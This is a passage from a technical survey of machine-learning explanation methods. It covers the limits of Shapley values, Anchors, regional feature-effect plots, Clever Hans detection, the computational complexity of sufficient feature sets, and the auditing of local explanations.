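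Bilodeau and colleagues' example fits the first assumption poorly because the feature is not continuous. Researchers studying cancer trials had taken Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion, which a trial either applies or doesn't, had no effect on the survival results. Scores can still mislead about yes-or-no features. In the two-feature model, with fair coin flips as the background, the first feature scores 0.125 at the input (1, 0), although switching it to 0 leaves the output unchanged.

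Since the theorem concerns the worst case, scores might still work for most models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the network's response with the response inferred from the scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The researchers suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough for local slopes to predict their responses well.

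They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model. To find out if a feature matters within some range, one can try many values in it. If there is a limit to how fast the output can change, a model that responds noticeably at one value must also respond at nearby values, so random trials will eventually detect the response. They calculate that, for ten features together, about 20,000 queries would detect a 1% change in output more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

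### Correlated features

Bilodeau and colleagues blame both the reliance on a distant baseline and the completeness requirement, which forces the scores to add up to a quantity few users need. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) also rejects completeness as too restrictive, but keeps linearity. It starts from indicator functions, which output 1 inside a region and 0 outside, and combines their attributions into attributions for the full model.

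Correlated features cause a separate difficulty. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a theorem showing that scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, while scores for groups of features can succeed.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved a related result about ranking features by their overall importance, and checked the proof in the programming language Lean. They showed that no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (without ties) if two features are so closely correlated that the random seed can determine which one a model relies on more. A faithful ranking must reverse the order of the two features when a retrained model relies more on the other one, while a stable ranking must keep the order the same. A complete ranking can't avoid this conflict by ranking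 the features equally. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68%.

This result matters less for explaining a single prediction, because the two rankings describe different models and may both be correct. But it matters a great deal to a lender that retrains its model monthly and tells applicants which feature counted most against them.

### When an explanation narrows down the model

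In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extended the negative results to gradients and counterfactuals. They begin with the class of models that, as far as the user knows, might have produced the output. Seeing the output f(x) for an input x rules out every model that gives x a different output. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the remaining class enough to make it less flexible, which they measure by how well models in the class can fit random labels. An explanation that only restates the output is perfectly faithful to the model but uninformative, because it rules out no further models.

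The table summarises their results for models with bounded outputs.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the user knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | the gradient is bounded and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP scores | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a fixed limit |
| Some input with a different decision | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth has a fixed limit |
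| The nearest input with a different decision | none of these classes | no further condition needed for these classes |

A simple proof for gradients starts with any differentiable model that fits the random labels. The model can be changed within a tiny neighbourhood of x to have the required gradient at x, without changing its outputs for the labelled inputs. Knowing the gradient therefore doesn't make the class any less flexible.

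This seems to contradict a proposition by Bilodeau and colleagues that gradients always reveal whether a model responds to a feature within a small enough neighbourhood. But their proposition fixes the size of the neighbourhood before the model is chosen, which cannot work for a rich class of models. Whatever the size, one model may be constant throughout the neighbourhood and another may be flat at x but steep elsewhere in it, and both have a gradient of zero at x. The neighbourhood has to depend on the model, and one cannot tell from the gradient how small it must be.

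Günther and colleagues show that adding a radius and a guaranteed limit on how fast the gradient changes within it makes the explanation informative for every differentiable model with a bounded gradient. The guarantee serves as a domain condition, since the user can determine from it where the linear formula is roughly right.

One objection is that an explanation of one decision need not reveal anything about others. Günther and colleagues reply that all the common methods probe the model at other inputs, so their explanations ought to constrain what it does there. This reply is persuasive for anyone who wants to audit a model or change a decision, but less so for someone who asked only why an output is above average. If a model adds up separate functions of each feature, SHAP correctly reports how far each feature's contribution is from its average. Günther and colleagues nevertheless prove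 that these scores are uninformative by their definition when the functions can be trees of any depth. Under the same definition, even a slight reduction in flexibility makes an explanation informative, so an informative explanation may still be of little use.

Counterfactuals do best in the table when they are guaranteed to be the nearest. Every input closer to x than the nearest counterfactual gets the same decision as x, so the explanation covers a whole region as well as one case with a different outcome. This is the kind of generalisation Buijsman asks for. Practical algorithms don't guarantee the nearest counterfactual, because they search for a nearby input and may miss a nearer one. Wachter and colleagues restart their search from several random points and keep the best result, which makes a miss less likely but still possible. An applicant who is told that £45,000 would have been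 enough may therefore have needed only £38,000.

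## Explanations that cover part of a model's inputs

The region that a nearest counterfactual covers is hard to use, because an applicant can't easily tell whether somebody else falls within a certain distance of them across 35 features. A region is easier to use if it has a short description, such as "applicants with a high income and no debts". Researchers have looked for such regions either by widening the explanation of a single prediction or by dividing up an explanation of the whole model.

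### Anchors

LIME does not specify which inputs its scores apply to. Suppose a network classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and LIME gives the word "not" a positive score in a review that contains "not bad". A reader might then expect "not" to count in favour of a film in a review that contains "not good". In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) replaced the scores with a rule. For the first review, the rule is that the network almost always predicts "positive" if "not" and "bad" are both present.

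A rule A is a list of conditions, all of them true of the input x. Let D be a distribution of other inputs z, such as rows from a dataset or versions of a review with some words replaced. Then

precision(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), if z satisfies A
coverage(A) = the probability that z satisfies A.

The rule is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. Among anchors, they prefer the one with the largest coverage. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of the method, defined precision the same way but looked for the shortest rule.

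The lender's model from earlier sections illustrates the trade-off between the two quantities. It approves applicants who have a high income and either no debts or a guarantor. Suppose the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, and we want to explain why it approved someone with a high income, no debts and no guarantor.

| Conditions in the rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 1 |
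| No guarantor | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| No debts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| High income | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| High income, no guarantor | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| High income, no debts | 1 | 0.25 |

Only the last of these is an anchor. Its precision is 1, so the two features form a sufficient feature set, and the rule explains the approval of everyone who satisfies it. A rule with precision below 1 gives a statistical explanation, which depends on who is in D. If only 4% of high-income applicants had debts and no guarantor, "high income" alone would have a precision of 0.96 and count as an anchor, even though it would give the wrong answer for those 4%.

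Calculating precision exactly would mean running the model on every input that satisfies the rule, and the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore estimate precision from samples and build the rule one condition at a time. In each round, the algorithm has to find the most precise candidate with as few runs of the model as possible, which statisticians call a multi-armed bandit problem. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper limit on each candidate's precision. It draws more samples for the leading candidate and for whichever other candidate has the highest upper limit, and it stops when that upper limit exceeds the leading candidate's lower limit by no more than a set tolerance. For the lender's model, the search would choose "high income" in the first round and add "no debts" in the second.

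A search that keeps only one rule cannot undo a bad early choice, so the full version keeps ten candidates in each round and returns the anchor with the largest coverage. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) reports that the default software looks for the shortest anchor instead, because coverage can take a lot of computation. Short rules usually cover more, but a rule with one rare word may apply to fewer reviews than a rule with two common words. *MAnchors* (2025) keeps the original objective and speeds up the search by reusing and adapting rules.

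Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors with three kinds of model on each of three tabular datasets. Average precision on new cases ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, so it mostly met the target. Coverage varied much more, with the average anchor applying to 28.6% of cases for a simple model of loan repayment but only 1.1% for a neural network that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again.

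Coverage is lowest for predictions near a decision boundary. One model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000 a year, and the anchor for this prediction needed nine conditions, including his age group, race, occupation and country. A reader can learn from such a rule that the prediction is fragile, but very little else. An anchor can also cover a worryingly wide range of inputs. When asked which animal was in a photograph, a system that answers questions about pictures answered "dog", and the anchor was the word "what". The system also answered "dog" to a nonsensical question about a toenail in a flowchart.

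### Where a prediction stops

An anchor gives no information about the inputs outside it. People who don't satisfy "high income and no debts" may still get a loan, if they have a high income and a guarantor. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, therefore look for a region A of inputs and a region B of outputs such that the output falls in B when the input is in A, and only then. They measure success by

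PNS(A, B) = P(f(z) in B, for z drawn from inside A) × P(f(z) not in B, for z drawn from outside A).

For the lender's anchor, the first factor is 1. Five of the six kinds of applicant outside it are refused, so the second factor is 5/6 and the product is 0.83. The wider rule "high income" scores 0.75, because everyone on a low income is refused but so are a quarter of the people on high incomes. The lender's full rule scores 1. A good score requires cases outside the rule with a different outcome, which provide the contrast that Buijsman asks of an explanation.

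This score can be too generous when an outcome is rare, though. Suppose a lender approves 1% of applicants, and a rule picks out only a tenth of the approvals. The lender refuses about 99.1% of the applicants outside the rule, so the rule scores 0.991 even though it misses nine approvals in ten. A reader who wants to know when approval stops would also need the share of all approvals that the rule includes.

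### Average effects that cancel

We can also start with the whole model and divide its inputs into regions. This usually begins with a partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. To draw one for a feature, we set that feature to the same value for every case in the data, leave the other features alone, average the model's outputs, and repeat for other values. Without the averaging, each case gives an individual curve, and the partial dependence curve is the average of these curves.

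Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, warn that opposite effects can disappear in such an average. Take the model

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ if x₂ > 0
f(x₁, x₂) = −x₁ otherwise,

and suppose that x₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative. Half of the individual curves for x₁ are the line v, and the other half are the line −v. Their average is

½v + ½(−v) = 0

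for every v. The plot for x₁ is therefore flat, although changing x₁ changes the output in every single case. If x₁ averages 0, the plot for x₂ is flat as well, and the two plots together suggest that the model ignores both of its inputs.

Dividing the cases by the sign of x₂ solves the problem. The average curve has a slope of +1 where x₂ is positive and −1 elsewhere. In each region it matches every individual curve, so it gives the output exactly. Each regional explanation is local relative to the two-clause rule, and together they cover every input. The flat line also covers every input, but it doesn't imply the output for any of them.

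### Finding the split

In practice, we don't know in advance that x₂ is the feature to split on. *REPID* (2022) introduced a way to find such splits for one feature's partial dependence plot by grouping individual curves of similar shape. GADGET, which Herbinger, Wright and colleagues introduced in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023), extends this method to several features at once and to other kinds of effect plot.

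Let hⱼ(v, i) be the individual curve of feature j for case i, shifted so that its average height is zero. The shift removes differences between cases that have nothing to do with feature j. The spread of the curves in a region A is

Rⱼ(A) = Σ_v Σ_{i in A} (hⱼ(v, i) − h̄ⱼ(v, A))²,

where h̄ⱼ(v, A) is the average curve in A. GADGET tries every available feature z and threshold t, divides A into the cases with x_z ≤ t and those with x_z > t, and chooses the split that minimises

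Σⱼ [Rⱼ(A_left) + Rⱼ(A_right)],

where the sum runs over the features whose effects we want to plot. It then splits each part again, until further splits achieve too little or a part becomes too small.

Suppose the example above has four cases, with x₂ equal to −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the curves for x₁ are drawn at v = −1, 0 and 1. Before any split, each curve contributes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 to the spread, for a total of 8. Splitting between x₂ = 1 and x₂ = 2 reduces the total only to 5.3, because two falling curves and one rising curve stay together. Splitting at x₂ = 0 reduces it to 0, so GADGET chooses that split. Herbinger and colleagues ran GADGET on a neural network trained on similar data, with slopes of +3 and −3, and it split the data almost exactly where the slope changed sign.

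Correlated features make the search less reliable, because setting one feature to v and leaving the rest alone creates cases that never occur. When Herbinger and colleagues made two features correlate at 0.9, GADGET with partial dependence chose the wrong feature for its first split in 30% of the runs on a neural network. It never did so with accumulated local effects, which add up the effects of small changes to realistic cases.

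Smooth interactions are a more basic difficulty. If the model is f = x₁x₂ and x₂ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the slope for x₁ equals x₂, so it takes every value in that range. Each time the regions are halved along x₂, the variance of the slope within each region falls to a quarter, but it never reaches zero. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that regional methods work best when effects change abruptly, and that smooth changes may require so many regions that the explanation becomes hard to read.

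### Bicycles and defendants

A common test case is a record of hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, DC, in 2011 and 2012. Herbinger and colleagues trained a random forest to predict the number of rentals, then applied GADGET to the effects of the hour and of whether it was a working day. GADGET split the data once, into working and non-working days, which removed 88% of the spread. Predictions peak at the morning and evening rush hours on working days, and around the afternoon on other days. The single curve for all days mixes these two patterns, so it does not accurately describe either type of day.

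They also trained a model on ProPublica's data about the COMPAS program, using 3,373 defendants. GADGET divided the defendants by age and then by number of previous crimes, and the resulting four regions removed 86% of the spread. Over all defendants, the model predicted only a slightly higher risk for Black defendants than for white ones. The difference was larger among people over 32 with many previous crimes and among younger people with few. An auditor who saw only the average could easily have missed this. (It is a finding about their model, not about COMPAS itself, which they could not query.)

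*GRANITE* generalises these methods by splitting the inputs into regions where different ways of scoring features agree. In the cancelling example, x₁ scores zero if the score is based on the average curve, but high if it is based on individual curves. Within each region, the two scores agree. For a model built from many small decision trees and fitted to the bicycle data, 30% of the original disagreement remained after one round of splitting, 12% after two, and 4% after three.

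All these percentages measure how similar the curves in a region are, not how well they reproduce the model's outputs. Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024) address this in *Effector*, a software package for regional effects that they have since extended. For a neural network trained on the bicycle data, the sum of one global curve per feature reproduces 70.3% of the variance in the network's outputs. Using regional curves for the hour and the temperature raises this to 90.2%. The package rejected a separate split for the working-day feature because the split for the hour already captured the same interaction.

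Gkolemis and colleagues conclude that someone who studies these curves understands 90.2% of the model's behaviour, which seems too strong. If the network's outputs vary about as much as the actual rentals do, the unexplained 9.8% of the variance corresponds to a typical error of about 57 rentals an hour. The 90.2% figure is also an average, so the error in any particular hour could be larger.

One way to remove this error is to use the regional curves as the model. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) does this with a class of models called CALMs. A CALM has one or more curves for each feature, and the values of other features determine which curve applies. The model adds a constant to the values from the curves that apply, one per feature, and classifiers then transform this sum into a prediction. On 24 datasets, CALMs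 never did worse than models with a single curve per feature, and they needed only about eight extra curves.

Each feature in a CALM has its own regions, and the regions of different features overlap. For the bicycle data, the curve for the hour depends on whether it is a working day, and the curve for the temperature depends on the hour. An input at 8 a.m. on a Tuesday belongs to one region for each feature, and these don't conflict because the two curves supply different terms of one sum. But the overlap makes a single plot harder to read. When the hour passes a certain point, the model switches to a different temperature curve, so the prediction may jump where the hour's own curve is smooth. The published plots mark these points with a dotted line.

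### Choosing representative explanations

Local explanations can also be combined into a wider one. Carrillo and colleagues describe going from single cases to groups of cases and then to the whole model by aggregating what is learned at each step. How much of the model the result explains depends on how the explanations are aggregated.

The simplest method is to select a few explanations for someone to read. LIME came with a procedure for this, called SP-LIME, where SP stands for "submodular pick". It puts the scores for many inputs into a table W, with a row for each input and a column for each feature. The importance of feature j is

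Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|),

so a feature that matters in many explanations gets a high value. The procedure then picks a fixed number of inputs whose explanations together include features with the greatest total importance. It does this greedily, adding whichever input contributes most that the earlier choices lack. Two explanations that mention the same words add little to each other, so the reader sees more variety than in a random selection.

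The result covers only the neighbourhoods of the chosen inputs. It shows which features matter for some inputs, but two of the explanations may conflict on a feature's effect, as with "not" in the film reviews. If the boundaries of the neighbourhoods aren't stated, the reader can't tell which explanation applies to a new review.

Ribeiro and colleagues adapted the procedure to anchors by picking the rules that together apply to as many cases as possible. For one model of re-arrests, a random anchor covered 4.8% of new cases on average, while ten anchors chosen this way covered about half. The ten rules explain the cases they apply to, apart from the errors that their precision allows. The other half remain unexplained, but the reader can recognise them because no rule applies.

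### Averaging Shapley values

A popular way to rank features over a whole dataset is to compute each feature's Shapley value for every input and average the absolute values. Without absolute values, positive and negative scores could cancel. For example, suppose a model outputs x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are each −1 or 1 and all four combinations are equally likely. Each feature's Shapley value is half the output, so the plain average is 0 for both features, while the average absolute value is 0.5.

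These averages summarise the local explanations and correctly show that both features matter, but they don't explain the same things. The model g = (x₁ + x₂)/2 also gives both features an average of 0.5, yet for the input (−1, −1) it outputs −1 where f outputs 1. The averages alone are not enough to work out either model's outputs, or even to tell whether raising x₁ raises the output. They support at most a general statement about how far each feature moves predictions from the average prediction.

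Averaging within regions keeps more of the information. If we restrict both the inputs and the background to x₂ = 1, the averages for x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0 for f, and 0.5 and 0 for g. The second feature no longer gets any credit because the region fixes its value. But f gives the same averages for x₂ = −1, where the slope is reversed, so the averages still don't show the direction of the effect.

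### Clustering heatmaps

Averages can also hide behaviour that occurs in a minority of cases. Lapuschkin and colleagues' *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), a method for finding such cases. SpRAy starts with a heatmap for each image, which shows how much each pixel contributed to the score for a class. It shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups similar ones with a clustering algorithm. A person then inspects the groups.

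Lapuschkin and colleagues used heatmaps to explain the decisions of an image classifier trained on a standard collection of photographs. In one group of horse pictures, the heatmaps were brightest on a line of text in the corner of the picture, which named its source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised a horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

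Someone looking at ten random heatmaps of horses would have had about an 11% chance of seeing no tag. If a flaw affected only 1% of the pictures, the chance of missing it would be 90%, so clustering is most valuable for rare flaws. It probably works best when the flaw appears in the same part of each picture, as the tag did, because the method compares heatmaps position by position.

However, a cluster summarizes the predictions in it and does not by itself explain them. The heatmaps suggested that the classifier relied on the tag, but the experiments with altered pictures were needed to confirm this. The algorithm also puts each picture in one group, although a picture may contain both a tag and a clearly visible horse. Placing a picture in the "tag" group doesn't show that the classifier would have failed without the tag, so each picture in that group needs its own test.

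Amoukou and Brunel turn clusters into explanations more directly. They train one model with all the features and others that each lack one feature, then record how much each reduced model's error increases on each case. They cluster cases with similar increases and explain each case by its cluster's average increases. In their two-part model, x₃ matters only if x₆ is positive, so a good model trained without x₃ has no additional error on cases with a negative x₆. x₃ should therefore get a score of zero on those cases. LIME and Shapley values do not guarantee this.

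These scores measure how much less accurately a newly trained model predicts the true outcome without a feature, whereas the local methods they are meant to replace explain why the existing model gave its output. The regions also have no short description, because a new case joins the cluster whose members it most resembles. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger and colleagues prefer decision trees to clustering for this reason.

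### Merging local rules

Rules are the easiest local explanations to combine without losing what they explain. Four exact rules are enough for the lender's model:

- high income and no debts: approve
- high income and a guarantor: approve
- low income: refuse
- debts and no guarantor: refuse.

Together, the rules cover all eight kinds of applicant. Two rules apply to someone with a high income, no debts and a guarantor, but both lead to approval. Exact rules for the same model cannot conflict, because each gives the model's actual output. One can therefore merge the first two into "high income and either no debts or a guarantor", which covers the same applicants.

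Merging rules is riskier when it also simplifies them. The two approval rules share only the high-income condition, and a merged rule with that condition alone would be wrong for a quarter of the people it covers. Setzu and colleagues' GLocalX (2021) merges local rules step by step into more general ones that imitate the model. A more general rule may cover inputs that none of the original rules did, so its accuracy needs to be checked on those inputs.

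Approximate rules can also contradict each other. Suppose two anchors predict different classes, and each has a precision of 0.95 and covers 20% of cases from the same distribution. At least one anchor is wrong for every case in the overlap. Each is wrong for 5% of the cases it covers, or 1% of all cases, so the overlap contains at most 2% of all cases. Ribeiro and colleagues likewise expect such conflicts to be unlikely, and they suggest alerting the user and perhaps requiring a higher precision. This is reasonable for the rules as a set, but it does not help an applicant in the overlap. Running the model shows which anchor is right, but that anchor's conditions cannot be the whole reason for the prediction, since the applicant also meets the other anchor's conditions and the model does not follow that rule.

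## The cost of finding and checking local and global explanations

Before anyone can use a rule such as "high income and no debts", someone has to find it. One might expect a computer to find a local explanation faster than a global one, because it has fewer outputs to account for. For some models this is true, but for others the global explanation is easier to find. (The time a search takes is a separate matter from the length of the explanation, since a short rule can be very hard to find.)

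### Sufficient feature sets

Most of the proven results concern sufficient feature sets. Let (x_S; z) be the input that takes its values for the features in S from x and all its other values from z. The set S is locally sufficient at x if

f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every input z,

and globally sufficient if this holds for every x as well. The lender's model from earlier sections, which approves applicants who have a high income and either no debts or a guarantor, has these smallest locally sufficient sets:

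| Applicant | Decision | Smallest locally sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | refuse | {income} |
| High income, debts, no guarantor | refuse | {debts, guarantor} |
| High income, no debts, no guarantor | approve | {income, debts} |
| High income, debts, guarantor | approve | {income, guarantor} |
| High income, no debts, guarantor | approve | {income, debts} or {income, guarantor} |

Only the set of all three features is globally sufficient. Without the guarantor, for example, two applicants with high incomes and debts would look the same but get different decisions.

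By definition, a globally sufficient set is locally sufficient at every input, so the smallest local set is never larger than the smallest global one. But a local set, with the applicant's values filled in, gives a rule for deducing decisions, whereas a global set only lists the features the model responds to.

### Why the smallest global set is unique

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) linked local and global explanations through contrastive sets. A set of features is contrastive at an input if changing some or all of them can change the output. Every globally sufficient set shares a feature with every contrastive set at every input, because otherwise the output could change without any change to the sufficient set. Any set that shares a feature with all the local contrastive sets is also globally sufficient, so the smallest such set is the smallest globally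 sufficient set. Bassan and colleagues call this a duality. In the lender's model, each of the three features can reverse somebody's decision on its own, so the globally sufficient set has to contain all three.

They also proved that there is only one globally sufficient set from which no feature can be removed. Suppose S and T are both globally sufficient, and the inputs x and z agree on the features that S and T share. Let y take the features in S from x and the rest from z. Then y agrees with x on S, so f(y) = f(x). It also agrees with z on T, because the only features of T that come from x are shared ones, so f(y) = f(z). Hence f(x) = f(z), which means that the shared features are sufficient by themselves. (One of the paper's illustrations overlooks this. It gives {1,2}, {2,3,4} and {4,5,6} as a model's contrastive sets and {2,4} as the smallest set that meets them, but {1,4} meets them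 too.)

A single prediction can have very many locally sufficient sets. Suppose a model approves anyone who has at least 10 of 20 favourable features. For an applicant with all 20, any 10 features are sufficient and no 9 are, so there are 184,756 smallest sufficient sets.

### Checking a set and choosing one

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can verify a "yes" in polynomial time, given suitable evidence. coNP is the class for which it can verify a "no" in the same way. For example, two inputs that agree on a set of features but get different outputs prove that the set is not globally sufficient. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that ask whether some choice passes a test in coNP. The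 complete problems of a class are its hardest, and most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for those of NP, coNP or Σ₂ᵖ.

Bassan and colleagues compared the tasks of checking whether a given set is sufficient and finding the smallest sufficient set. The table combines their results with earlier ones.

| Model | Task | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | check a set | polynomial | coNP-complete |
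| Linear model | find the smallest | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | check a set | polynomial | polynomial |
| Decision tree | find the smallest | NP-complete | polynomial |
| ReLU network | check a set | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| ReLU network | find the smallest | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

Finding the smallest set is harder globally for linear models, but harder locally for trees and networks.

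Suppose a linear model gives 15, 10, 6 and 1 points for four features and approves anyone with at least 26. For an applicant with all four, we can find the smallest set of features that guarantees approval, whatever the other features are, by adding features from largest to smallest until their points total at least 26. This takes three features, since the largest two total only 25. Sorting the features by size works because each one's contribution to the score is independent of the others.

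The global question is whether a feature ever matters. The one-point feature matters only if some combination of the others gives exactly 25 points, and 15 + 10 does. If approval took 30 points, the others would have to give exactly 29, which they cannot. With 50 other features, there are more than a quadrillion combinations. Deciding whether any combination gives an exact total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, but it is hard only when the points are numbers with many digits. If they are small whole numbers, a computer can list every total the features can reach, and the list stays short.

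Decision trees don't have this problem. To check whether a set is globally sufficient, we compare every pair of leaves that give different outputs. If the conditions leading to two such leaves don't conflict on any feature in the set, the set is not sufficient. A tree with 121 leaves has at most 7,260 pairs. To find the smallest sufficient set, we start with all the features and drop each one that is not needed. Because the smallest global set is unique, the order in which we drop features doesn't change the result.

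For local explanations, the order in which features are dropped can change the result. For an applicant with a low income, debts and no guarantor, dropping income first leaves {debts, guarantor}, but dropping debts first can leave {income}. To be sure of finding the smallest set, an algorithm may have to try a vast number of sets. For neural networks, each of these sets also needs a hard check, whereas the global search needs only one hard check per feature.

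The reversal therefore depends on asking for the smallest set. For a single prediction of a decision tree, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a set from which no feature can be dropped, though it may not be the smallest such set. An applicant might well be satisfied with "you have debts and no guarantor", even though "your income is low" is shorter.

These classes also describe the worst case. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) argues that such problems are rarely intractable in practice. Programs for an NP-complete problem in logic routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, and researchers have found rigorous explanations for random forests faster than heuristic methods produce theirs. The classes are better evidence of where the difficulty comes from than of how long a particular search will take.

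### Which inputs count

The uniqueness proof assumes that the mixed input y is allowed. If two features have the same value in every allowed input, either can replace the other, so there may be several smallest sets.

Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, measured the difference on a decision tree that recognises handwritten digits. Each image had sixteen blocks, each with one of four brightness levels. For the 510 distinct inputs in the test data, eleven blocks were enough to determine every output, and five different sets of eleven worked. For all 4.3 billion combinations of brightness levels, the smallest set was unique and contained fifteen blocks. Some of those combinations don't look like handwriting, so the fifteen-block set may account for inputs that nobody needs explained.

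Simas also proved that restricting the allowed inputs can make the smallest globally sufficient set harder to find. When logic circuits specify the model and its allowed inputs, the problem is coNP-complete if every combination of values is allowed, but Σ₂ᵖ-complete if some are excluded. A narrower domain allows a smaller set, but finding it again requires choosing between sets, which is what made the local problem hard.

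### Ensembles

Explaining even one prediction can be computationally hard when a model combines the votes of many simpler ones. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied local explanations of such ensembles in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient to determine the prediction takes polynomial time for one decision tree but is coNP-complete for an ensemble of trees. Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete for one tree and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for an ensemble. Exact Shapley values take polynomial time to compute for one tree if the features are independent, but are intractable for an ensemble.

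An ensemble of trees is easier to explain when it has few trees, but making each tree small doesn't help. One leaf from each tree determines all the votes, so an algorithm can check every combination of leaves. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, while 100 trees with eight leaves each have about 10⁹⁰. For a fixed number of trees, most of the explanations that Bassan and colleagues studied can be computed in polynomial time. The exception is the smallest sufficient set, which is hard to find even for one tree.

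Checking an explanation of an ensemble is coNP-complete even if the ensemble has only two linear models. Suppose one model votes to approve applicants with at least 25 points, the other votes to approve those with at most 25, and approval needs both votes. The ensemble then approves only applicants with exactly 25 points, so checking again involves the subset-sum problem.

### Sets that usually settle the output

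A set of features that determines every output may include nearly all of them, as with the fifteen blocks out of sixteen. Probabilistic explanations relax the requirement that the set always determine the output. The local relevance of a set K at x is the probability that f(z) = f(x) for a random input z that agrees with x on K, which is how Anchors defines precision. The global relevance of K is the average of its local relevance over random inputs x.

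Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, found that this averaging makes the search much easier. Adding a feature to a set can lower its local relevance but never its global relevance. In the anchors example, where the lender's eight kinds of applicant were equally common, adding "no guarantor" to "high income" lowered the precision from 0.75 to 0.5. Global relevance can't fall because splitting a group never lowers the average probability that two random members of the same group get the same decision. That probability is p² + (1 − p)² for a group in which a share p gets approval. In the example, adding the guarantor raises global relevance from 0.81 to 0.875.

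To find a global set of features with a required relevance, we can start with all the features and remove them one at a time until removing any other would bring the relevance below the required level. Global relevance never rises when features are removed, so removing several at once would also bring it below that level. For a local explanation, removing several at once may still be possible, so the same procedure can stop too early. Bassan and colleagues proved that the global search takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, if the random inputs come from a finite dataset. The local search has no polynomial-time algorithm for neural networks or tree ensembles unless P = NP.

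The global search may not find the smallest set, because there can now be more than one minimal set. If the lender requires a relevance of 0.85, {income, debts} and {income, guarantor} both qualify, and removing any feature from either would disqualify it. But Bassan and colleagues showed that, for a fixed dataset and independent features, adding the most useful feature at each step gives a global set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. For local sets, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any such bound unless P = NP, even if the dataset contains a single case.

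A local explanation can be hard to find even when the dataset contains only one case. Suppose that case is a refused applicant z, and we want to copy as few features as possible from an approved applicant x into z so that the network approves. The network could be built to approve only if the copied features either encode the solution to a hard puzzle or include every feature on a much longer list. Any algorithm that found a set close to the smallest in size would then reveal whether the puzzle had a solution. In the global version, x must also come from the dataset, so with only one case x and z are identical and the problem is no longer hard. Part of the advantage of global explanations therefore comes from considering only cases in the dataset.

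*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* addresses this limitation, since a dataset covers only a negligible part of a large input space. It assumes that the features are independent and that every combination of values can occur. If the two decisions are coded as +1 and −1, and f_K(x) is the average output over inputs that agree with x on K, then

global relevance of K = (1 + the average of f_K(x)²) / 2.

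For {income}, f_K is −1 for low incomes and ½ for high ones. The average square is 0.625, which gives 0.81 again. This average is a sum of contributions from single features and combinations of features. The paper's algorithm queries the model to find the large contributions, discards features with little influence, and tries every set of at most k of the rest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the relevance of the set it returns is within ε of the best possible. The running time is polynomial in the number of features, in ln(1/δ) and in (ck/ε)ᵏ, where c is the largest number of values a feature can take, so the algorithm can handle many features as long as k is small. For the corresponding local problem, earlier results rule out useful approximations of the smallest set even for decision trees, unless P = NP.

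In tests on networks trained on nine real datasets, the algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs. Adding the most useful feature at each step found it in 211, but the relevance of the resulting set was never more than 0.018 below the best. This method took a fraction of a second, while the new algorithm could take from 4 to 41 minutes. The new algorithm's clear advantage was on artificial models such as parity, where no feature helps until the set contains all the relevant ones. Its formal guarantee was loose in these tests, because ε was 0.35 and even the empty set has a relevance of at least 0.5 when there are two classes.

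### Checking explanations without access to the model

All these searches assume that whoever explains the model is honest. A company that screens job applications has a reason to prefer explanations that make it look fair. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines whether outsiders could detect false explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations that people received.

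In their setting, an explanation of f at x is a region R_x containing x and a simple classifier g_x that is supposed to imitate f there. Its local loss is

L(x) = the probability that g_x(x′) ≠ f(x′), for a random case x′ in R_x.

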